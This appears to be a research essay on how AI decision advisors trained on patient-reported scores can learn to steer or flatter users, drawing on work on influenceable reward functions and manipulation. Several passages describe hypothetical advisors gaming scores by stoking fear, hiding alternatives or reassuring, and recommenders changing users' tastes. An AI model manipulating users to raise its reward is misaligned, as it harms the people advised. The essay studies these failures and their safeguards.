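Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences when someone asks about them. Much of this evidence comes from gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets. The safer one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, people priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

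Economists ran experiments with stronger incentives and tighter controls to discredit this result, but kept finding it. It disappeared only in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. A patient who chooses just once between surgery and radiotherapy has no such repetition, feedback or penalties.

People are also inconsistent when they weigh lives against money. Slovic describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people chose directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. Slovic and his colleagues think people tend to go by the most important feature when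 they choose, but think more about the trade-off when they fill in a number.

The format of a values clarification exercise could matter in the same way. The same person might have revealed different values in the ranking task and the paired comparisons that Yılmaz and colleagues used.

In *Are patient decision aids effective?*, Shaffer and Hulsey (2009) argue that values clarification exercises may help shape people's preferences instead of discovering them, which makes concordance between values and choices a doubtful test of an aid. Nelson and colleagues accepted that clarifying values is central to deciding under uncertainty, but doubted that decision aids, as designed in 2007, could or should do it. They wanted research on the ethical and methodological problems before anyone endorsed the exercises for routine use. Witteman and colleagues later found that the exercises slightly reduce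 choices that conflict with stated values, but this doesn't settle whether the exercises shape preferences, because it takes the stated values as the standard.

Another response is to accept a role in building people's values. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), told designers of surveys on environmental goods to work as architects who build "a defensible expression of value" rather than archaeologists who uncover one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic cites, applied the idea to medicine. If patients form their preferences while a doctor informs them, the doctor can't just supply facts and leave the rest to them. MacLean wanted doctors to help construct preferences consciously, without dominating the patient, but offered no simple rules.

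People can still have values, because Slovic's claim is about complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices. A man may have no idea how leakage compares with bowel trouble and still be quite sure he wants to see his grandchildren grow up.

### Which values should count?

Suppose that before talking to an advisor, the man says he worries most about leakage, which points to radiotherapy. By the end of the conversation, he worries most about leaving the cancer in his body, and he has surgery. As with the two job offers, whether his choice counts as concordant depends on whether the developer uses his values from before or after the conversation.

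The reason to use the values he stated before the advice is that the advisor had no chance to influence them. But they may be too crude to use. The patients whom Howard and colleagues surveyed gave the highest ratings to aims that can conflict, and nobody can weigh a harm they have never heard of. Shaffer and Hulsey give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which eases the symptoms of menopause and protects against osteoporosis but raises the risk of breast cancer, heart disease and stroke. A woman who knows only that it relieves hot flushes will give no weight to strokes. If an advisor tells her about them and she decides against the treatment, her decision would count as a failure in a score based on her earlier values.

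Values stated after the advice would include her concern about strokes. They are also the values she acts on, and if people construct preferences as they go, she may have had no settled view until then. But these are the values an advisor can influence most easily, and they may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) studied the coherence shifting described earlier and found that preferences that shifted during a decision had returned to where they started a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

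A more demanding standard is what the person would value if they knew all the relevant facts. It would include the woman's concern about strokes and exclude any concern that rested on a false claim. But the same facts can lead to different preferences depending on how they are presented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die.

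Facts also can't fully convey what living with a condition is like. Shaffer and Hulsey cite a study in which patients with chronic conditions, such as those on dialysis, had a better quality of life than healthy people predicted. A man who has lived with leakage for years knows more about it than someone who is still choosing. But he has also got used to it, so it isn't obvious that a newly diagnosed man should adopt his values.

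Asking people later, after they have reflected, gives temporary shifts time to fade and lets people see how the choice turned out. But people adapt to what they chose, and persuasion can last, as it did in the chatbot experiment on moral judgements. The developer would still need to know why someone's answer had changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which discusses AI systems trained on moral judgements that shift over time, suggests giving some answers more weight than others if people have legitimately changed their minds, and using methods that tolerate noise if their answers vary at random.

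The last candidate is the values the person would have had without the advisor. A trial with a control group could estimate these for a group, though not for any one person, and comparing them with the values of people who used the advisor would isolate its effect. But life without an advisor is not neutral either, since the man might have formed his view from an advert or a pushy brother-in-law. Under this standard, a good therapist would also get no credit for helping people change in ways they would not have managed alone.

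The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) discuss in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, proposes that people whose values change should base decisions on a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. Someone still has to set the weights, and if the advisor can affect the person's future values, it can also affect the combination.

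### A reward that changes with the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the same difficulty mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of an AI system that acts over time is a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and one fixed reward function that gives each step a value.

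Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person judges a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so the system's action $a_t$ can change both the outside situation $s$ and the person. The value of a step is $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and people in different cognitive states can value the same step differently.

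In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob values each showing at −100 in his original state and at +100 once he has changed, so the total value of ten showings in a row depends on whether they are judged by his original values or his changed ones.

| Who judges | Total for ten showings |
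|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The numbers alone don't justify siding with the original Bob, as most readers will, because the same numbers could describe someone who hates their first run and then comes to love running. The researchers conclude that it may not be possible to identify the right standard from the mathematical structure of a case.

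### Why common training methods reward influence

Developers who assume that preferences are fixed still choose whose judgement counts, often without noticing. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time uses the person's judgement at each moment. In Bob's case, the first showing gives a reward of -100 and each later one gives +100, so changing him increases the total reward if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where there are two possible reward functions and the person cannot return to the original one. If the average long-run reward is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing the person.

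People rate a reply after reading it, so training on their ratings is closer to using their judgement at the end. Flattery can therefore raise the ratings, and a concordance score based on values collected after the conversation has the same weakness.

Using the person's initial judgement can lock people into the values they started with, even though it looks safer. The researchers imagine a developer who learns a user's preferences once, while the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then trains a therapy chatbot to satisfy those preferences. The chatbot would encourage the unhealthy patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

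This objective can also reward changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but needs encouragement. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that serves Derek's original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out influence that takes many steps or whose benefits come late. But clickbait works in a single step, and a system that plans only one step ahead can't account for the user trusting it less later.

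### Eight standards and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which amounts to a different idea of what an aligned system should do.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Protection against changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any weight for earlier objections |
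| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Room to change one's mind, and possibly later happiness |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgements the person would have had without the system | Help in improving on that path; unwanted influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | All help that changes preferences, and often any action |
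| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Long-term planning; quick influence such as clickbait remains |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Neutrality, since someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to have | Most actions whenever those judgements disagree |

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) It allows a way of acting, $\pi$, only if

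$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ means doing nothing. Among the ways of acting that pass, it picks one that cannot improve by one judgement without getting worse by another. Some influence is therefore allowed, as long as no possible version of the person would rather the system had never acted.

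This standard is very strict for decision support. Suppose the man with prostate cancer wrongly believes that surgery causes less leakage than radiotherapy, and the advisor corrects him. He cares most about leakage, so he switches to radiotherapy. But he could have come to care most about bowel trouble, which is more common after radiotherapy. Judged by that priority, he would have been better off if the advisor had not corrected him. If the advisor had to satisfy both judgements, it might not be allowed to correct his mistake.

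The eight objectives cover most of the values that concordance could be scored against. Initial reward roughly matches the values a person states before the advice, and privileged reward roughly matches the values they would have after full information. Final reward matches the values they state later, and natural shifts reward matches the values they would have had without the advisor. None of the eight both rules out bad influence and allows good influence in all the researchers' examples.

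These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues built them to prove that each objective can fail, so they don't show how often it would fail with real users. The model also assumes that the designer knows every judgement a person could come to have and how the system's actions would change it. The difficulty remains even with this complete knowledge, which makes it more serious. For an AI advisor, a more important gap is that the model can't directly represent what people think about being influenced. For example, a patient might say, "Tell me if you think I'm giving leakage too much weight, but don't keep pressing me."

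The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people often help friends through big decisions in ways that both find acceptable, without any theory of whose preferences should count.

### The cost of holding people to their old values

If influence is so risky, a developer might prefer an assistant that always refers back to what the user originally said. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model what could happen if everyone had such an assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of the user's values $V$, which it updates at a rate $\lambda$:

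$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)M(t) + \lambda V(t)$$

The user's values are also drawn towards the assistant's estimate with strength $\alpha$, and towards the values that suit their current circumstances with strength $w$. If those circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, and one leaves out the influence of other people and random variation, these rules imply that the user's values lag behind by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

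With no pull from the assistant, the lag is $v/w$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the lag is three times as long. If the assistant updates faster, with $\lambda$ at 0.4, the lag is one and a half times as long as with no pull.

Users in this model rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if the values they share no longer fit the users' circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change. The model describes long-term use, and its strengths of influence are assumptions, so we can infer little from it about a single conversation. However, a sudden change such as a cancer diagnosis could make a person's old values a poor guide. A man who said at 50 that he would never want surgery may want it at 65 when he has a tumour.

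### What makes influence manipulative?

All these standards compare a person's values at different times or under different conditions. Another approach is to ask how the advisor changed those values. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most accounts under three ideas: bypassing or undermining reason, trickery, and pressure.

Influence can bypass reason by going unnoticed. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which would cover an advisor that quietly mentions a drawback of radiotherapy in every reply. But this definition misses most nagging and guilt trips, which are manipulative even though people usually notice them. Counting all non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, since it would include dressing up for a date and graphic warnings about smoking. Some philosophers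 therefore focus on whether the influence makes people respond worse to the reasons they have.

Trickery means getting someone to hold a false belief, feel an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, or pay too much attention to something that matters little. The man who came to worry most about leaving the cancer in his body was tricked if the advisor stoked that fear even though his chance of survival is nearly the same with radiotherapy as with surgery. The advisor could have tricked him this way using only true sentences.

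Manipulative pressure stops short of force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. An AI advisor that kept bringing up surgery until the man gave in would be doing something similar.

An advisor can't avoid influencing people, but this doesn't excuse choosing whatever influence raises a score. One might argue that all influence is equally legitimate, since people often construct their preferences during a conversation. A doctor has to mention either survival or death first, so on this view the doctor may as well pick the order that leads to the better choice. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job off the train just as the doors close.

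It is less clear whether an AI system without intentions can manipulate anyone. One answer is that manipulation requires no particular state of mind, and another is that such systems exert only something like manipulation. On Michael Klenk's account, which doesn't depend on what the system intends, an influence is manipulative if whoever exerts it disregards whether it reveals reasons to the other person.

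That description closely fits training on concordance. The advisor earns the same reward for the man's match whether he changed his mind because of an accurate risk figure or a groundless fear. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about AI training in general. A developer who looks only at whether a system satisfies expressed preferences can't tell whether it respects people's agency or shapes what they want.

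Manipulation can also leave people better off. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would say the friend was right, but that helping her honestly would have been better. The philosopher Sarah Buss questions whether manipulation undermines autonomy at all, since the person still makes the choice. The usual reply is that someone with false information is less able to get what they chose to pursue.

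### Is a contented user worse off?

Suppose the frightened man has his operation. A year later he leaks urine but has got used to it, says he would choose surgery again, and is grateful to the advisor. His concordance, conflict, satisfaction and regret scores are all excellent.

On a simple desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that his desires are satisfied. If only present desires count, someone whose desires have been changed to fit what he has loses nothing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster objected to this reasoning with the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied desires would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, but the fox thinks they are sour only because it can't have them.

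Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in his account, people adapt without realising it, to escape the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. This fits the man's change of heart after the operation better than the one before it. He could still have had radiotherapy when he talked to the advisor, but a year later he can't undo the surgery, and deciding that leakage isn't so bad spares him some distress.

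Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes Elster's complaint that these preferences are not autonomous from the objections of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen and Nussbaum judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and worry that people who live with deprivation may learn to want little, so their contentment hides how badly off they are. Nussbaum examined this problem for women in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). By Sen and Nussbaum's standard, the man's loss of bladder control is still a loss even if he no longer minds it. But he could have lost bowel control with radiotherapy, so the standard doesn't show that he chose wrongly.

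Other desire theories count only the desires a person would have if well informed. On these theories, the man is worse off if he would have wanted radiotherapy once he understood that his chance of survival was nearly the same with either treatment. If he would have wanted surgery anyway, the advisor's scare tactics made no difference to how well his life went.

Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and many versions include knowledge and autonomy. On these views, the man lost something when the advisor gave him a distorted picture and steered his choice, even if he would have chosen surgery anyway. The lists usually include happiness and health too, so he could still be better off overall than a man who chose freely and regrets it. The usual objection is that someone has to write the list. A developer confident about what is good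 for people might use the list to justify steering them, though including autonomy counts against this.

Contentment with what one has can also be wise. Slovic quotes the Talmud's answer to who is rich: "One who is content with his portion." The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that they differ from irrational ones in how the person appraises them.

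For the man, that could mean rereading the conversation, knowing that the advisor had played on his fear. If he still stands by his reasons for having surgery, Bruckner's test gives some grounds for accepting his contentment. If he feels the advisor frightened him into surgery, his high scores are poor evidence that the advisor helped him. But he would be judging this after a year of getting used to the result, and perhaps with the same advisor there to reassure him.

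## Which measures and training methods are harder to game?

Some scores are harder than others to raise without helping the user, though none can settle whether a contented user was well advised. Nobody seems to have tested these measures and training methods on an advisor trained on decision-support scores, so we can mostly only reason about how such an advisor would game them.

### Recording values before the advice

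The simplest protection against steering is to ask people what matters to them before the advisor says anything, then score their choice against those answers. With the two job offers, an advisor wouldn't raise its score by urging the person to give pay more weight, because job B would still count as the better match.

The drawback is that the advisor gets no credit when people learn something, as with the woman who turns down hormone treatment after hearing about strokes. Asking people again from time to time doesn't fully solve this because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone whom a system has kept attached to their old preferences may just restate them.

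A developer could instead ask people for their preferences again whenever the facts change. Sim, Quek and colleagues did this in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), using a prototype AI proxy for decisions about resuscitation. Fifteen people set their preferences before each of five imagined scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the proxy in 86.7% of decisions. This is encouraging, but agreement in such a small study can't show that the proxy understood them.

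Early values also leave a loophole if the developer relies on the person's own ratings of the options. Suppose the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6, but the advisor persuades the person that job A's hours are better than they are. If the person raises A's free-time rating from 3 to 5.4, A scores 6.84 and beats B's 6.8. The developer would need to get the facts about the jobs from another source and collect the weights with a fixed form that the advisor does not administer.

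### Testing what people know

An advisor that only reassures patients can more easily make them say they feel informed than get them to pass a factual test. Sepucha's group included such tests in its Decision Quality Instruments. Dowie and Kaltoft (2020), in *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept*, describe the version for breast cancer surgery, which has 15 factual questions. The pass mark is the average score of patients who have seen a decision aid, if that average is available. Under the strictest scoring, a patient counts as a success only if she passes and received the treatment that matched her goals.

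*Decision Quality*, a page from MGH Decision Sciences, which developed the instruments, reports that joint-replacement patients who met both conditions had less regret and more confidence. In the breast surgery survey, concordance alone made little difference to either.

An advisor could still teach to the test. If every patient got the same 15 questions, training would favour drilling those answers and skipping everything else. Drawing the questions at random from a larger pool would help. With 100 facts in the pool and ten questions per patient, an advisor that taught only 15 facts would prepare a patient for an average of 1.5 questions. The pool would still omit anything its writers hadn't thought of.

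A pass mark creates its own distortion because the advisor gets no credit for teaching someone who has already passed, or for helping someone who knows very little learn slightly more. More fundamentally, Dowie and Kaltoft quote Elwyn and Miron-Shatz, who doubt that everyone needs the same fixed amount of knowledge to deliberate well. For example, a man who would refuse an operation under any circumstances may not need to know how often it causes leakage.

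### Taking away the reward for certainty

Dropping the three uncertainty items from the Decisional Conflict Scale would remove the most direct reward for falsely saying that one of two equal jobs is better. It would do much less to remove the reward for general reassurance. In the earlier example, reassurance cut the score from 50 to 34. Without the uncertainty items, it would still cut the score to 36.5, below the 37.5 associated with delay. Using a shorter questionnaire might make the problem worse. Kaltoft and colleagues note that the four-question version of the scale, called SURE, gives uncertainty a quarter of the total, compared with 19% in the full version.

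MyDecisionQuality is a more thorough redesign. Kaltoft, Cunich and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing decision quality in patient-centred care requires a preference-sensitive measure*, let each person decide how much each part of the score should count. Four of its eight criteria concern the content of the decision: the options, their effects, how much those effects matter and how likely they are. The others are trust, support, control and commitment. The person weights the criteria as early as possible and rates the decision on each one soon after making it. The score is

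$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i r_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and each rating $r_i$ runs from 0 to 1. The instrument also reports $w_i(1-r_i)$ for each criterion, which is how much the total would rise if that rating were perfect.

Under this system, an advisor doesn't lose points for honestly reporting a tie. The developers contrast this with the Satisfaction with Decision scale, whose item "The decision I made was the best possible choice for me" doesn't allow for a tie.

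But every rating is the person's own opinion, and the instrument has no factual test by design. Suppose someone weights the criteria equally and rates each at 0.5, for a total score of 0.5. If reassurance raises the ratings for trust, support, control and commitment to 1, the score rises to 0.75. If the advisor also collects the weights, and talks up those four criteria until the person gives them 70% of the weight, the score rises to 0.85.

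The evidence for MyDecisionQuality is thin. The team invited an estimated few hundred researchers to comment on a draft, and 20 completed the questionnaire. Dowie and Kaltoft argue that standard validation tests don't suit a measure of this kind. They may be right, but that leaves little evidence that people with higher scores make better decisions. Dowie declares a financial interest in the software used to run the measure.

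### Waiting for regret

Regret looks harder to fake, because the person has lived with the choice. Dowie and Kaltoft accept past regret as useful input to the next decision, but they reject it as a way to judge a past one. Bad luck can make someone regret a good choice, and people also talk themselves into being happy with what they have done.

Before the survey, an advisor could exploit that tendency by sending the man with prostate cancer a few messages about how sensible his choice was. It could also hide an alternative, since a man who never learned that radiotherapy was possible can't wish he had chosen it. Giving honest information might improve its score little by comparison, since the decision aids in the 2024 Cochrane review barely changed regret.

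Regret is also uncommon, so a reward model would have few examples to learn from. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the survey of cancer patients mentioned earlier, classed 77% of its 309 patients as having low regret and only 28 as having high regret.

The questionnaire had separate questions about patients' regret over how they had decided, which option they had picked and how it had turned out. In this sample, the group with the most regret about outcomes also had the most regret about how they had decided. Either bad decisions led to bad results, or bad results made people think worse of how they had decided. Using only the questions about how patients decided may therefore not remove luck from a developer's score.

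Patients whose conflict scores were ten points higher were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be in the high-regret group. Because patients filled in both questionnaires together, Guo and colleagues recommend measuring conflict before the decision and regret later. A developer who added both scores from a single survey would partly count the same feeling twice.

They also suspect that patients played down their regret because members of the team treating them asked the questions. An advisor that asks its own users whether they regret taking its advice would have the same problem.

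### Auditing the conversation

A user can't complain about a harm that the advisor never mentioned, but an independent auditor with a list of the main options and harms can notice the omission. The auditor could also check whether the advisor asked about the person's priorities before making a recommendation. Sharma and colleagues propose a similar approach for training, using a preference model that includes the user's empowerment as an explicit signal, but they did not build one.

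Auditing thousands of conversations would require a language model as the grader, and such graders have biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for these biases with pairs of replies that differ in a single feature, comparing how often models and people prefer the version with that feature. The researchers also add contrasting examples to the training data to correct the bias. A developer could test an auditor similarly, by deleting the mention of one harm from a balanced transcript or adding a line of praise, and checking that the grade falls.

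An advisor can most easily game a checklist by mentioning every harm once, in flat language, and spending the rest of the conversation on the benefits of one option. Counting the words spent on each option would catch crude cases. But giving the options equal space isn't balanced if one is riskier, and no transcript can show what the person understood.

### Hindsight ratings and scores kept out of training

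In the shopping experiment, hindsight ratings removed most of the reward for false claims. But the customers' needs were fixed, and Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the user's needs are not. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Because its training rewarded her future satisfaction, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health pleases her more than encouraging good habits. It supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied.

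Alice would rate this assistant highly in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues expect final judgements to give a system even more freedom to influence people than judgements made along the way, since Alice's original request no longer counts at all. A developer could have her judge the outcome by the values she stated at the start, but that brings back the problem of locking her into them.

Another safeguard is to keep at least one score out of training and watch whether it rises along with the reward. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes changed as they used a recommender system. A system that planned ahead achieved engagement of 7.49, against 5.71 for one that looked only at the next choice. Judged by the users' original tastes, however, the system that planned ahead scored −0.08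 and the other scored 1.99. A developer who tracked only engagement would have picked the system that changed its users more.

An extra score is a useful check only if it has different weaknesses from the reward used in training. User satisfaction would be a poor check on an advisor trained to lower decisional conflict, because flattery can improve both scores. A factual test with new questions would be better.

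A held-out score also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best held-out score, that score has become a target. By the best-of-*n* formula given earlier, picking the best of 20 amounts very roughly to 2.0 nats of optimisation, compared with 0.19 for the better of two.

### Combining scores

An advisor will put its effort wherever it earns the most points per unit of effort, so adding several scores together may not be safer than trusting one. Suppose it has ten units of effort to split between informing and reassuring. Each unit of informing adds 1 to a knowledge score, each unit of reassurance adds 2 to a satisfaction score, and neither score can go above 10. The highest-scoring split depends on how the developer combines the two scores.

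| Reward | Effort on informing | Effort on reassuring | Knowledge | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lower of the two scores | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Satisfaction, if knowledge reaches 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

If the score simply adds satisfaction and knowledge, the advisor maximises satisfaction before it puts any effort into informing patients. Requiring a minimum level of knowledge protects the harder goal of informing them best here, and the strictest scoring of the Decision Quality Instruments works in a similar way. But no rule helps much if the advisor can fake the protected part. If patients can pass the knowledge test by memorising answers, the advisor will meet the requirement with little effort and devote the rest to reassurance.

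### Limiting how far training can go

Penalising a model for moving away from its starting point helped in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. But such a limit applies to the total amount of change, and some harmful changes are small by this measure. If one kind of reply goes from a share $p$ of all replies to a share $q$, the KL divergence must be at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

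Raising agreement with mistaken users from 20% to 50% can move a model as little as 0.22 nats from its starting point, hardly more than picking the better of two replies does. Raising a rare kind of reply from 2% to 50% moves it at least 1.27 nats. A limit of half a nat would therefore allow the first change and prevent the second, so it protects people better against bizarre advice than against ordinary flattery, which most models already produce some of the time. Any faults in the starting model also remain, and a tighter limit leaves less room to learn anything useful.

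Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with mistaken users, which directly targets flattery. An advisor could still side with users by choosing what to emphasise, and a detector of open agreement would probably miss this.

### Removing the incentive to influence people

Another approach is to change the reward so that influencing someone's values earns nothing. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something like a person's preferences "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. Let $U(a, z)$ be the reward for action $a$ when the person's preferences are $z$. Ordinary training and their method maximise different things:

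$$\text{ordinary: } U(a, z_a) \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } U(a, z_{\bar a})$$

Here $z_a$ stands for the preferences that the action leads to, and $z_{\bar a}$ for those the person would have had under a default action $\bar a$. The system still earns reward for its effects on the world, except those it achieves by changing the person's preferences.

In one illustration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path by a river. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10 if it is clear. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay put whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

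For the two job offers, training would calculate concordance as if the weight on pay had stayed at 0.4, so the advisor would gain nothing by persuading the user that pay matters more. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The developer can simulate what a trusted system would have done, assume a rule for how preferences normally drift, or freeze preferences at their starting point, which is close to scoring against values recorded before the advice.

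The team tested all three in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each version slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The drift did not stop, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

The main condition for the method to be safe is that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. That condition may not hold for people in the middle of a hard choice. Coherence shifting moves their weights even without an advisor, and the neutral chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested moved participants' stated values. An advisor with no incentive to steer people could therefore do so by accident. The calculation also requires a simulation of the person or strong assumptions, because experiments alone can't show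 how someone's preferences would have developed beyond a single step.

In a 2022 study, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalised a recommender for influencing users' tastes. They trained a model on past behaviour to predict how those tastes would change under a new recommender. They then rewarded the recommender for choices that would suit users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, weighting all three equally.

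| Recommender that plans ahead | Judged by current tastes | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With training on the simulated users themselves, engagement fell by about 30%, while the other two scores rose sharply. Training on the learned model of users gave similar results, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. This reward is a simple sum, and it probably worked because changing users' tastes raises one part of it and lowers the others.

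The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. It overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. An advisor could exploit that kind of error by changing people in ways the model fails to predict. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so we can't tell from the results how much a penalty would achieve with real users.

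The standard in both methods can be the path a person would have taken without the system. An advisor trained to that standard would get little or no reward for helping the man with prostate cancer discover what he cares about.

### Agents that ask and don't advise

An advisor that only asks questions can't recommend the wrong option, though it can still influence what people think about. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Reflecti-Mate* and tested it with 128 people facing a big decision, such as whether to change jobs or end a relationship. Participants wrote down their thoughts alone, then chatted with an agent for at least ten turns.

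Reflecti-Mate sorts each thought into feelings and values, outside circumstances, or past experience. It gives each category a coverage score, which is the number of thoughts plus the number of elaborations on them. Someone who has listed three thoughts about salary and moving costs, with four elaborations, has 7 points for outside circumstances. If they have only 1 point for feelings and values, the agent may ask what their heart wants. At other times it asks a follow-up question about a thought they have barely developed. A comparison agent used the same language model and was instructed to pursue the same goals, but kept no such record.

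Among Reflecti-Mate users, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them "integrate head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of those who used the comparison agent. The shares who felt the agent had helped them elaborate on their thoughts did not differ significantly (72% and 79%). Although its instructions were neutral, the comparison agent also drew people towards analytical language, even if they had started out writing mostly about emotions or experiences. Reflecti-Mate left more of their original style in place.

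Part of Reflecti-Mate's advantage may come from its wording, because its scripted questions mention the user's "heart" and "gut feelings" and the survey item uses the same words. The language analysis has a similar weakness, because it counts past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition and the agent asks people about their past. The study did not measure what anyone decided. Ten participants across the two groups were frustrated at getting only questions or had expected advice, so training on satisfaction might well teach the agent to give its opinion.

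A follow-up shows how much such an agent can steer a conversation just by choosing the topic. In *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026), the agent paused the conversation whenever it was about to change direction. It told users which pattern it had noticed in their thoughts, asked why they thought the pattern was there, and let them decide what to discuss next. Across 232 such moments with 62 people, users chose the direction the agent would have taken only 45.3% of the time.

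Of those who continued, 74.4% moved away from the category they had covered most, so they weren't simply avoiding new topics. The most common explanation for a one-sided pattern, at 27.6%, was that they had deliberately focused on what mattered most to them. An agent that changed the subject without telling them would have treated that deliberate choice as an oversight.

Letting users choose the direction makes this kind of steering visible, and a developer could add that choice to almost any advisor. Rewarding broad coverage would undermine it, because the advisor could raise its score by drawing out thoughts the user considers irrelevant.

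### Three advisors compared

Suppose someone leans towards job A, although the weights they gave at the start favour job B. One advisor explains the trade-off, and the person takes B. Another talks up pay until the person's weights favour A, and they take A. A third praises the person's judgement without discussing either job, and they take A with their weights unchanged. The table shows how much each measure would probably reward each advisor. The entries are inferences from the arguments above, not data.

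Concordance with the first weights, unseen factual questions, the audit and the path-specific reward all clearly favour the advisor that informs over the other two. If the advisor had instead reminded the person of a forgotten debt, and they had sensibly taken A for the money, concordance with the first weights would be low and the path-specific reward would include no credit for the reminder. The factual questions and the audit could still show that the advice was good.

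| Measure | Informs | Steers | Reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance with weights given afterwards | High | High | Low |
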